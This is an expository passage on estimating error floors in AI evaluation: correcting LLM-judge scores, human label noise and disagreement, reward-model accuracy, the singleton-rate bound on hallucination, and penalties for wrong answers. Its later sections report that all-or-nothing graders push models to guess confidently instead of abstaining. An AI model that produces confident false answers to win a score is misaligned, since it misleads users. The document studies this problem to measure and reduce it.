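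### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

The judge's error rates have to come from answers that people have also marked, and a small number of these leaves a lot of uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected accuracy as approximately:

[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − A)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + A² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²

P is the judge's pass rate on n answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of answers that people have marked wrong and right. Dividing by J² magnifies every source of uncertainty when the judge is poor.

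Suppose the judge marks 10,000 answers and people mark a random 200, of which about 40 are wrong. The correction then gives an error rate of 20% with a 95% interval of about ±6.1 points. This is wider than the ±5.5 points from the 200 human labels alone, mainly because 40 wrong answers are too few to estimate the judge's false-positive rate precisely. If the judge passed only 10% of wrong answers, the corrected interval would shrink to about ±3 points.

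A method called PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the same labels. It starts with the accuracy in the human-marked sample and adjusts it if the judge's scores suggest that the sample was unusually easy or hard:

accuracy = human accuracy on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

If people mark 78% of the sample as right, while the judge passes 85% of the sample and 86.4% of all answers, the sample was probably a little harder than average. The estimate is therefore raised by the 1.4-point difference between the judge's two pass rates, multiplied by a weight λ. This weight depends on how well the judge tracks the human labels and is about 0.79 here, which gives an estimate of 79.1%. With a useless judge, λ falls towards zero and the estimate depends only on the human labels.

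| Method | 95% interval around a 20% error rate |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | ±5.5 points |
| Judge's scores, corrected with the formula | ±6.1 points |
| Human labels and judge combined with PPI++ | ±4.1 points |

Lee and colleagues prefer the formula because, unlike PPI++, it stays valid when the marked sample has a different mix of right and wrong answers from the full set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. For error attribution, it is usually safer to draw a fresh random sample of each policy's answers and use PPI++, because the judge's error rates may differ between policies. The sample should be random because concentrating on answers the model was unsure about can under-represent its confident mistakes, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns.

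*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb based on simulations. A judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The squared correlation for the judge in this example is 0.46. Arawjo's software does not report statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo also advises against using bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

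His firmest advice is never to run significance tests on raw judge scores, even if the judge agrees closely with people. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

### When people are the judges

These corrections all assume that the human labels are right. The best-known result against that assumption comes from Wen and colleagues, but its figures are now mostly of historical interest because of bugs that Chandna and colleagues found. The 2024 result was that training raised human approval by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8. By those figures, a developer who used the same evaluators as the reference would have recorded a large improvement in a model that had become slightly worse.

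More recent audits have found ordinary mistakes in human labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined the test portion of HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences between answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 labelling errors, but all three AI models consulted agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong, so neither number gives a reliable error rate.

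Using experts reduces errors in the reference judgements but doesn't eliminate them. Three experts had reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and Aggarwal and Hu still flagged 23% of the tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's judges look fairly accurate. On tasks with known status, they caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Putting those rates into the correction formula lowers the estimate only slightly, to 22%.

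Automatic audits can't replace experts on every question either. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues that expert ratings remain the standard where the judgement is partly about values, as in safety and mental health. For factual questions, the information available to the expert, such as the product sheet in the phone example, often matters more.

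## Estimating how much error comes from ambiguous human judgements

Annotators sometimes disagree about which of two answers is better because some of them missed the right choice. Their mistaken labels make a good model look worse than it is, but collecting more labels averages the mistakes out. In other cases neither answer is better, or each is better for different people. More labels then only measure the split more precisely, and any model that has to pick one answer will have some error that can't be removed.

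### Two ways to get 68% agreement

Suppose two annotators compare the same pairs of answers and agree on 68% of them. Two very different situations would produce this figure.

In the careless-annotator case, every pair has a right choice and each annotator finds it 80% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

In the coin-flip case, 36% of the pairs have an obvious choice that everyone makes. On the other 64%, each annotator might as well toss a coin. They agree on all the obvious pairs and half the others:

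0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68

The noise ceiling is the highest expected score any predictor can get against labels like these. A perfect predictor matches a single label 80% of the time with careless annotators and 68% of the time with coin flips. Agreement between people is therefore not itself a ceiling. When annotators are careless, a model can match their labels more often than they match each other's, because comparing two annotators counts the mistakes of both.

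Collecting more labels helps only when annotators disagree because of carelessness. The majority of five careless annotators is right 94% of the time. When people are evenly split on a pair, the majority of five predicts a sixth person's choice no better than a guess.

A third label per pair doesn't distinguish the two cases. Three people choosing between two options are either unanimous, which gives three agreeing pairs of people, or split 2–1, which gives one. The share of unanimous trios therefore follows from the agreement rate, whatever the cause of the disagreement:

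(3 × 0.68 − 1) / 2 = 0.52

With four labels, the two cases finally look different.

| Split among four labels | Careless annotators | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 41.1% | 44.0% |
| 3–1 | 43.5% | 32.0% |
| 2–2 | 15.4% | 24.0% |

Four labels are the minimum, and the developer should look at the whole table. Distinguishing the two cases reliably would take about 2,300 pairs using the share of unanimous votes, but only about 140 using the share of 3–1 splits.

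Even then, the four labels show only whether disagreement is concentrated on certain pairs, not why. If 64% of the pairs were mathematical proofs too hard for the annotators to check, their guesses would produce the coin-flip column even though every pair had a right choice. Distinguishing this case from real ambiguity would take better-informed annotators.

### From a reward model's score to its error rate

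Suppose a reward model picks the same answer as a single fresh label on 74% of pairs. With careless annotators, its true accuracy, a, follows from the two ways of matching a label:

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.74, so a = 0.90

The reward model is wrong on 10% of the pairs, not 26%. This error rate is higher than the model's 6-point gap from the ceiling because some of its wrong choices match wrong labels.

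In the coin-flip case, the ceiling is 68%, so a score of 74% could only come from sampling luck. A score that high on enough fresh labels can therefore rule out the coin-flip explanation without repeat labelling.

The 10% figure assumes that the annotators are equally skilled and make mistakes independently. Unequal skill changes it moderately. For example, the annotators would also agree 68% of the time if one were always right and the other were right 68% of the time. The ceiling on agreement with a randomly chosen label would then be 84%, and the reward model would be wrong on about 15% of pairs.

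Mistakes that annotators share are a bigger problem than independent ones. Suppose all annotators prefer the same confident, wrong answer on 10% of pairs and are right 77% of the time on the rest. Two annotators would still agree on about 68% of pairs. A reward model that was always right would match their labels 69% of the time, but one that also preferred the confident, wrong answers would match them 79% of the time. Collecting more labels from the same people would not reveal the problem.

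### A ceiling for emotion labels

In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) tried to estimate the error floor for GoEmotions, a collection of 57,828 texts that annotators labelled with emotions. If 60% of annotators would label a text "joy", the best guess is joy, and it differs from a random annotator's label 40% of the time. Averaging this minimum error over all texts gives the floor.

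GoEmotions has only 3.4 annotators per text on average, which makes the minimum error hard to estimate. When all three annotators of a text choose joy, the simplest estimate of the minimum error for that text is zero, although a fourth might have chosen something else. Statisticians have several corrections for this bias, but the corrections give different results. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the simplest estimate of the minimum error was 25.8% and a corrected one was 39.1%. A standard classifier had an error rate of 38.8%, which leaves plenty of room to improve under the first estimate but is already below the minimum under the second. Across all the methods Inoshita tried, the estimated irreducible share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%.

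Inoshita also uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory that turns uncertainty about the label into a minimum error rate e:

H ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(K − 1)

H is the uncertainty in the labels in bits, K is the number of classes, and h(e) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability e. The inequality always holds but is often weak. If annotators split evenly between two of seven emotions, H is 1 bit and the inequality gives a minimum error of only about 15%, when the true minimum is 50%. Inoshita therefore bases the main result on the direct calculation.

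Inoshita started from the lowest estimate and removed the disagreement that a simple model attributes to annotator noise, to get a floor that holds for every estimator. Inoshita used separate groups of annotators to estimate the floor and to score the classifier, so that chance patterns in one set of labels couldn't affect both. This gave a floor of 15.0%, or 39% of the classifier's error. Other reasonable settings lowered the share to about 34%, and Inoshita concludes that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible. The same approach gave 41% for offensive language and 36% for irony.

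The claim is cautious, but it still depends on the noise model. Inoshita acknowledges that with so few labels per text, the data can't fully separate the effect of removing noise from small-sample bias. The share is also specific to one classifier. GPT-4o-mini made errors on 52.6% of the same texts, so the same floor accounted for only 28.5% of its errors.

### Noise rates in preference data

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated noise rates for five public datasets without repeat labels. It used Cleanlab, a program that flags a label as suspect when a trained model's predictions make it look unlikely.

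| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The 47.8% figure for SHP could come from careless annotators, pairs with no better answer or a weak predictor, so it doesn't show that nearly half the labels are wrong. If a model couldn't predict two-way labels at all, about half of them would contradict its guesses. The low figures are ambiguous too. GPT-4 produced the labels in UltraFeedback, and if it had a consistent bias, its labels would be easy to predict and Cleanlab would flag few of them.

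A high noise rate doesn't necessarily ruin a reward model. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, then repeated the training with 33.6% of the labels randomly flipped. Flips were most likely when two answers had similar scores.

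The best true reward that the small models could reach through best-of-N grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, with both clean and noisy labels. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. The growth is slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues fitted the height and slope of each curve separately, so the curves could fit well even if the noise did harm. Every pair in the experiment had a definite answer, and the mistakes were independent. The experiment supports the idea that reward models can average out that kind of noise, but it doesn't show what happens when pairs have no definite answer or annotators share a bias.

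### How the question changes the amount of disagreement

Experts can be almost unanimous when the questions are specific. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of professional tasks, such as producing a report from maps and spreadsheets. For each of 50 tasks, three experts independently checked one AI-made deliverable against a list of requirements. Any two experts agreed on 99.8% of the verdicts, and an AI grader agreed with the experts on 96.2%.

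With so little human noise, nearly all of the remaining disagreement is the grader's error. It passed 7.1% of the requirements that most experts failed and failed 2.1% of those that most experts passed. These rates come mainly from important, factual requirements, which Singh and colleagues selected for the study.

Comparing whole deliverables produces far more disagreement. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked experts to choose between a model's work and a professional's. The experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time, and an AI grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time. The grader seems to be only 5 points worse than a person, but its error rate depends on why the experts disagree. If the disagreement comes from coin flips, the grader is wrong on about 5% of the comparisons. If it comes from careless mistakes, each expert is right about 82% of the time and the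 grader is wrong on about 26%. (These are rough figures, because the experts could also declare a tie.)

A list of requirements doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity, because its author has already decided which requirements to include and how much weight to give each. Experts may agree that a report contains the required table and still disagree about whether the report is good.

An automated grader can also match the average judgement of people who disagree a lot with each other. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three graders with a background in German tax law agreed fully on only 3 of 20 statements, yet an automated grader closely tracked their combined judgement. This could be because averaging cancels out individual mistakes, or because the people and the program share a bias. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that human and automated scores were within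 ten percentage points of each other on 40% of assignments, compared with 46.7% for pairs of human scores. That comparison covers only ten assignments, which is too few to show whether the difference is real.

### Mistakes, differing values or no preference

Researchers disagree about what split votes usually mean. Those who treat them as noise can point to the near-unanimity in Singh and colleagues' study, which suggests that much disagreement disappears when the question is precise. They can also extend their noise models to account for less reliable annotators and harder items. But noise models assume that each item has a right answer, and people sometimes disagree even when they have all the facts and understand the question.

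Political questions are the clearest example. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported continued privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Most Malay respondents (73%) favoured the privileges, while most East Malaysians (65%) favoured equal treatment. Neither group's answer can reasonably be called an annotation error.

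Chua and colleagues argue that developers create some of the apparent conflict by asking for a single best answer. Malaysia's independence, for example, can reasonably be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In their study, three people from a pool of 20 Malaysian participants judged whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer.

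That 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have had more than one majority-accepted answer. The study shows that people often accept several answers when the form allows it, but evidence that they do so for coherent cultural or practical reasons has to come from their written explanations.

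A third possibility is that many annotators have no preference until somebody asks for one. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people often gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question asked months apart. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, which collects ratings of how harmful prompts are, one person scored two wordings of the same request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

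These are extreme cases, but inconsistency was common. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to very similar items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. When they removed the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

It is less clear that the inconsistent annotators lacked preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical answer very differently, and attributed 57% of them to having no preference. They had selected those cases for inconsistency, so the 57% doesn't apply to annotations in general. They also judged partly by the content. For example, they counted inconsistent ratings of a bland greeting as a sign of no preference, though inattention might explain some of those ratings. They reply that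 inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. The changed majority also doesn't show that the consistent annotators were right. Someone who rates almost everything at 100 will look very consistent, and the consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher.

### Three checks that separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if the developer collected more information.

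| Check | Mistakes | Differing values | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person judges the same pair again | Usually makes the right choice | Makes the same choice | Chooses at random again |
| Annotators get missing facts or clearer instructions | Disagreement shrinks | Disagreement remains | Choices may shift with the wording |
| The developer compares agreement within and between groups | Little difference | Higher within groups | Little difference |

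Asking annotators to label the same pairs again is especially useful for identifying differing values. In the 68% example, a careless annotator would repeat 68% of their earlier choices, the same rate at which two different annotators agree, and so would someone who tossed a coin on 64% of pairs. If people instead had firm but opposing values on those pairs, each would repeat every choice while still agreeing with others only 68% of the time. The repeats need to be far enough apart that people don't remember what they chose. Labels from four different people on each pair can help distinguish scattered mistakes from coin flips.

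Consistent ratings can also mislead. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will give stable ratings, so their disagreement will look like a difference in values even though they are answering different questions. Clearer instructions should remove this kind of disagreement. When the disagreement comes from missing facts, annotators need more context instead, such as the product sheet in the phone example.

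Grouping annotators can also lower the error floor. In the Malaysian survey, a predictor with no information about the respondents could match the answers of only about half of them. If it was told which respondents were Malay, it could match 73% of that group. Some of the apparent noise therefore came from missing information about the respondents. The developer should compare any such gain with the gain from dividing annotators at random, because small groups differ a little by chance.

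Standard reward models don't preserve these distinctions, because they reduce a split vote to a small difference between two scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that also estimate how widely opinions of each answer vary. Fang, Han and colleagues prove that choices between two answers can't determine the size of this spread, because doubling every average score and every spread would leave the predicted choices unchanged.

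If opinions follow a bell curve, two more yes-or-no questions about each answer are enough to estimate both the average opinion and how much opinions vary. One asks whether the answer clears a low bar, and the other whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2. If 84% of people say an answer clears the low bar and 16% say it clears the high one, the average opinion is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, these extra labels came from AI judges and other reward models, so how well people would answer the questions remains untested. The standard deviation also can't be used to tell whether opinions vary because of values or carelessness.

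### Does human supervision impose an error floor?

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, claims that a model trained mainly on human signals will always make more errors than the best possible model, however large it is and however much data it gets. The main theorem has three assumptions:

- Everything the model learns about the right answers comes through human signals, including labels, rankings and text that people selected.
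- With enough data, training finds the best possible fit to those signals.
- The predictor that best fits the human signals has a higher true error rate than the best predictor available.

The last assumption contains the conclusion. If the best fit to human signals is always worse than the best predictor, and training always finds the best fit, then the trained model must be worse than the best predictor. The theorem is valid, but it doesn't show that any real set of labels creates this gap.

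Annotation noise alone needn't create a floor. In the careless-annotator case, 20% of the labels are wrong, but the predictor that best matches them is still always right, so the extra error is zero. Rodriguez Dominguez nonetheless lists annotation noise as one of the floor's components. If a shared bias makes all annotators prefer the same confident but wrong answer on 10% of pairs, however, the predictor that best matches their labels is wrong on those pairs no matter how many labels the developer collects. That error is part of the grader gap, as long as the reference judgement doesn't share the bias.

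Rodriguez Dominguez derives versions of the result in six branches of theory, and at least one version is too strong. In that version, if human feedback distorts the true reward by an amount that varies between policies, the policy that scores best on the feedback must be worse than the truly best policy. But feedback that exactly doubled every true reward would distort it in this way without changing which policy is best.

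The more persuasive part of the argument is that training can't recover information that never reaches the model. If annotators give identical labels to a correct proof and a subtly flawed one, collecting more of their labels won't help the model distinguish the two. A proof checker would provide the missing information, and Rodriguez Dominguez accepts that the floor disappears when another signal fully reveals the right answer.

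The experiments add little support. On GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, adding a second signal to the human one raised accuracy at picking the correct solution from 69.6% to 100%, but the second signal was whether the answer matched the key. On real preference data, the reward models trained only on human labels scored between 35% and 46%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Their accuracy also generally rose as the training set grew from 2,000 to 16,000 pairs, so these results don't show that accuracy had reached a limit.

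## Estimating errors on facts the training data cannot teach

A language model may get a person's birthday wrong because the date never appeared in its training text. The error isn't due to ambiguity, since careful people who could see the birth certificate would all agree on the date. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often a base model, one that has only been pretrained, must get such facts wrong. The limit depends on something a developer can count, so it is a starting point for estimating this part of the error floor.

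### Why producing true statements is harder than recognising them

The proof begins with an easier task, which Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem. The model is given true statements from the training distribution mixed with an equal number of plausible false ones, chosen at random, and has to sort the true from the false. Any language model can attempt this without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| possible false statements, the model accepts a statement when it gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise.

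The model's sorting mistakes then put a lower limit on the errors in the text it generates:

generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of possible true statements, usually far smaller than |E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training distribution.

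The factor of 2 comes from considering the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. A false statement that the model accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. Each such statement therefore adds more than twice as much to the generation error as to the sorting error.

Now suppose the model rejects true statements that make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the mixture. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its output also consists of statements with a probability of 1/|E| or less. Very little of that output can be true, because there are at most |V| true statements with probabilities this low. Nearly all of the 30% is therefore false, which is again about twice the 15% sorting error.

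For questions and answers, |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the term is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points.

The result holds for any architecture. It assumes that every output is clearly valid or clearly wrong, which leaves out ambiguous judgements, and that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real text, with its misconceptions, to push the error rate higher. (They also derive a version for models that can't represent the sorting rule, which bears on the later tests of representation.)

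### The singleton rate

To apply this to birthdays, Kalai and colleagues define arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, so knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help with the next. "I don't know" also counts as valid.

If a birthday is absent from the training data, the finished model would be the same whatever the date was. For the proof, we can therefore treat the date as drawn at random after training ends. Whichever dates the model accepts or rejects for that person, its expected sorting error is one half. A calibrated model's error rate when answering is at least roughly twice its sorting error, so when it answers such a question, it is almost always wrong. Its overall error rate is at least roughly the share of the training distribution made up of answers it has never seen.

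Nobody can list the facts missing from the training data, but an idea of Alan Turing's lets us estimate the chance that a new example would contain one. If we remove one training example at random, its fact is missing from the remaining data only if it appeared exactly once in the full data. The share of training examples with such facts is therefore our estimate, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate.

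The singleton rate counts examples, not distinct facts. If ten training examples give Einstein's birthday six times, Marie Curie's twice and two obscure people's once each, the singleton rate is 20%, even though half of the four people appear only once. The model won't necessarily fail on the two obscure people, since it has seen their birthdays and may have memorised them. They only indicate how many other people's birthdays it hasn't seen.

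With N training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error ≥ singleton rate − 2/(fewest wrong answers to any question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The guarantee they prove is weaker, especially for smaller datasets.

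| | 1 million examples | 100 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Term for 364 wrong dates | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sampling term | −11.8 | −1.5 |
| Guaranteed error, before miscalibration | 7.7% | 18.0% |

Below about 330,000 examples, the proof is too loose for the formula to give a useful lower bound on the error, even though birthdays are no easier to guess from a small dataset. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises every date in the training data and picks dates at random for everyone else. Its error is at most 21.2% with one million examples and 20.1% with 100 million. For the larger dataset, the lowest error a calibrated model can reach is therefore between 18.0% and 20.1%.

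These figures assume that users ask about each fact as often as it appears in the training data. An assistant whose users ask mostly about celebrities should do better, and one for genealogists will probably do worse.

### Abstaining removes the errors but costs coverage

The guarantee is useful only when δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave too little probability to the statements it accepts, multiplying those probabilities by a common factor and rescaling the rest would reduce the training loss, so pretraining should already have made that correction. Nothing comparable keeps δ small during post-training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which proved an earlier version of the theorem without prompts or abstention, cites OpenAI's GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning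 and less so afterwards.

Suppose an assistant answers the birthdays it has seen and says "I don't know" to the rest, while answers about unseen birthdays make up 20% of the training distribution. The assistant never produces those answers, so δ is 20 percentage points and cancels the singleton rate. The bound falls to zero, which is correct because this assistant makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations, or plausible false statements, are inevitable.

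For a finished chatbot, the floor still depends on the scoring rule. If 200 of 1,000 birthday questions concern unseen dates and every answer must be a date, the floor is 19.9%, since one guess in 365 is right. If "I don't know" doesn't count as an error, the floor is zero, though the assistant leaves a fifth of the questions unanswered. A search engine that finds all 200 dates brings the floor to zero under either rule.

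Poor calibration alone doesn't prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, trace hallucination to a simpler quantity, the innovation rate, which is the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and only one in 365 is, a model with an innovation rate of 10% will produce false statements about 9.97% of the time on average, whether or not it is calibrated. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds weakened as the dataset grew, which left some hope that enough text would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava show that more text doesn't help if the innovation rate stays the same.

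The assumption fits birthdays better than arithmetic, because a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can produce true statements it has never seen. A model can avoid the problem by answering "I don't know", which makes no new claim about the world.

Producing a narrower range of output doesn't always make a low error rate possible. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies programs that generate strings from an unknown language. It constructs collections of languages for which the error rate stays at or above a chosen level, however much breadth the program gives up. These are worst cases built for a proof, so they can't be used to estimate a chatbot's error rate.

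### How all-or-nothing grading adds errors

Suppose the developer trains the assistant on those 1,000 questions with an all-or-nothing grader, which gives no credit for abstaining. Guessing on the 200 unseen birthdays scores about half a point in total, so training favours guessing and the assistant gives more than 199 wrong dates on average.

If the reference judgement accepts "I don't know", this error of almost 20% belongs to the grader gap, because a better grader would remove it. But supplying the missing dates would also remove it, even with the old grader. Either fix alone removes about 20 points of error, and adding the other removes no more. A developer who summed the two separate effects would therefore count the same error twice and get a total of about 40 points.

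The nine-point penalty that Kalai and colleagues attach to a 90% confidence threshold is one case of a general formula. For a threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a chance p of being right, the expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2, which would make guessing worthwhile whenever p is above about 67%.

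The later version in *Nature* has the right figure and adds an experiment. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave four leading models from 2025 the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA. They then tried a simple check in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree and abstains if they don't. The published scores imply roughly these rates:

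| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removed some right ones, so a developer who chose by accuracy would reject it. OpenAI's o4-mini is also slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on these questions. But o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

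The check raised all four models' scores when the prompt stated a one-point penalty for errors. It also raised them when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, but there the second step chose the better of two answers instead of abstaining, so the method was different. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than abstaining on every question. Stating the penalty was therefore not enough to stop them from guessing.

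Kalai and colleagues did not retrain any of the models. Their experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage a useful fix, but developers can't use it to estimate how many existing errors come from training against all-or-nothing graders.

### An objection to the incentive explanation

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, and that changing incentives can't cure it. A transformer must always produce a next token, so on their account it can't withhold an answer. Its probabilities also reflect how common a pattern is in text, so they give it no basis for deciding when to abstain. As evidence, they cite their Licensing Oracle, an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim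 fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

The point about tokens is weak because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, as Ackermann and Emanuilov accept. The SimpleQA results count against the more serious point about probabilities. Comparing two answers without outside information removed about two-thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers but only a seventh of its right ones. The model's output therefore contains some information, though imperfect, about whether it is right.

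The oracle's success is compatible with both explanations, because the oracle supplies information that the model lacks. Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that a better incentive can't give a model a birthday it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues don't claim that it can, since by their theorem the original errors come from pretraining.

### Finding out whether a fact was missing

The most direct test is to count how often a fact appears in the training data. This requires access to the data and a search that catches different wordings, such as "born on 4 May" and "her birthday is May 4th". The search should also count false versions of the fact, because a popular misconception may appear more often than the truth.

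If the training data states a fact correctly many times, that is strong evidence that missing information did not cause a model's error about it. Kalai and Vempala apply this reasoning to academic references. A published article is usually listed on its author's website, in several indexes and in other articles, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Models have nevertheless been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, which would make those errors policy limits.

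Another test is to put the fact in the prompt and ask again. It is more informative when the developer also has the count.

| | Right once the prompt contains the fact | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fact absent from the training data | Missing information | Missing information, plus a grader or policy problem |
| Fact common in the training data | Failure to store or recall the fact | Grader or policy problem |

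The prompt test alone would overestimate the floor, because giving an assistant a search engine corrects errors about facts it saw many times but failed to store, as well as facts it never saw. Kalai and Vempala recommend looking facts up in a database built only from the training data, which would help only with the facts it saw. The false "yes" about 5G belongs in the right-hand column, because the assistant already had the product information.

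A developer can also train models on invented facts whose frequency is known exactly. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 records of films, each with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%.

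That result fits the theorem, but only because miscalibration rose as well. At a singleton rate of 100%, miscalibration has to account for roughly the other 50 points. Using the singleton rate to predict the error rate would have overestimated it by a factor of two. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a lot with model type, model size and data, so they use the bound as a guide to direction rather than an equation.

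They then fine-tuned four older transformers on 10,000 invented biographies and again found fewer false statements when fewer facts were singletons. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training. This cut false statements from T5-Small, a small Google model, by about 40%, although the singleton rate did not change.

The 40% figure probably doesn't carry over to chatbots. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased false statements and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. The 40% also refers to biographies the model wrote freely. When a prompt asked for a particular fact, T5-Small ended up about as accurate as before the repetition, whereas ordinary training kept slowly improving accuracy. The repetition seems to have steered the model towards facts it had already learned,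 which helps little when someone asks about an obscure person.

### Answers that exist but are too hard to compute

Some questions contain enough information to determine the answer, but no practical method can extract it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking a model to decrypt a coded message. A model that can't break the code can't distinguish the right message from a random one, so if it is calibrated and always answers, it will almost always be wrong.

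A predictor with unlimited computing power could typically work out the key from the examples in its training data, so these errors are not strictly part of the floor. It still makes sense to report them separately, because no feasible model could avoid them.

### When a reward can't be learned from labels

Missing information can also limit the grader. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) consider a developer who draws several answers from a fixed model and wants to learn, from labelled examples, how to pick an acceptable one. The true reward is a yes-or-no rule from a known class, and the labels contain no mistakes. If the model gives an acceptable answer at least 10% of the time, 47 draws are enough to include one with 99% probability, so the difficulty is recognising it.

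Hanneke and colleagues prove that a finite number of labelled examples is enough if and only if the class of rules has a finite "alignment dimension". This dimension is the length of the longest list of questions, with two candidate answers each, that meets the following condition. For every way of declaring one answer in each pair right and the other wrong, the class must contain a rule that agrees.

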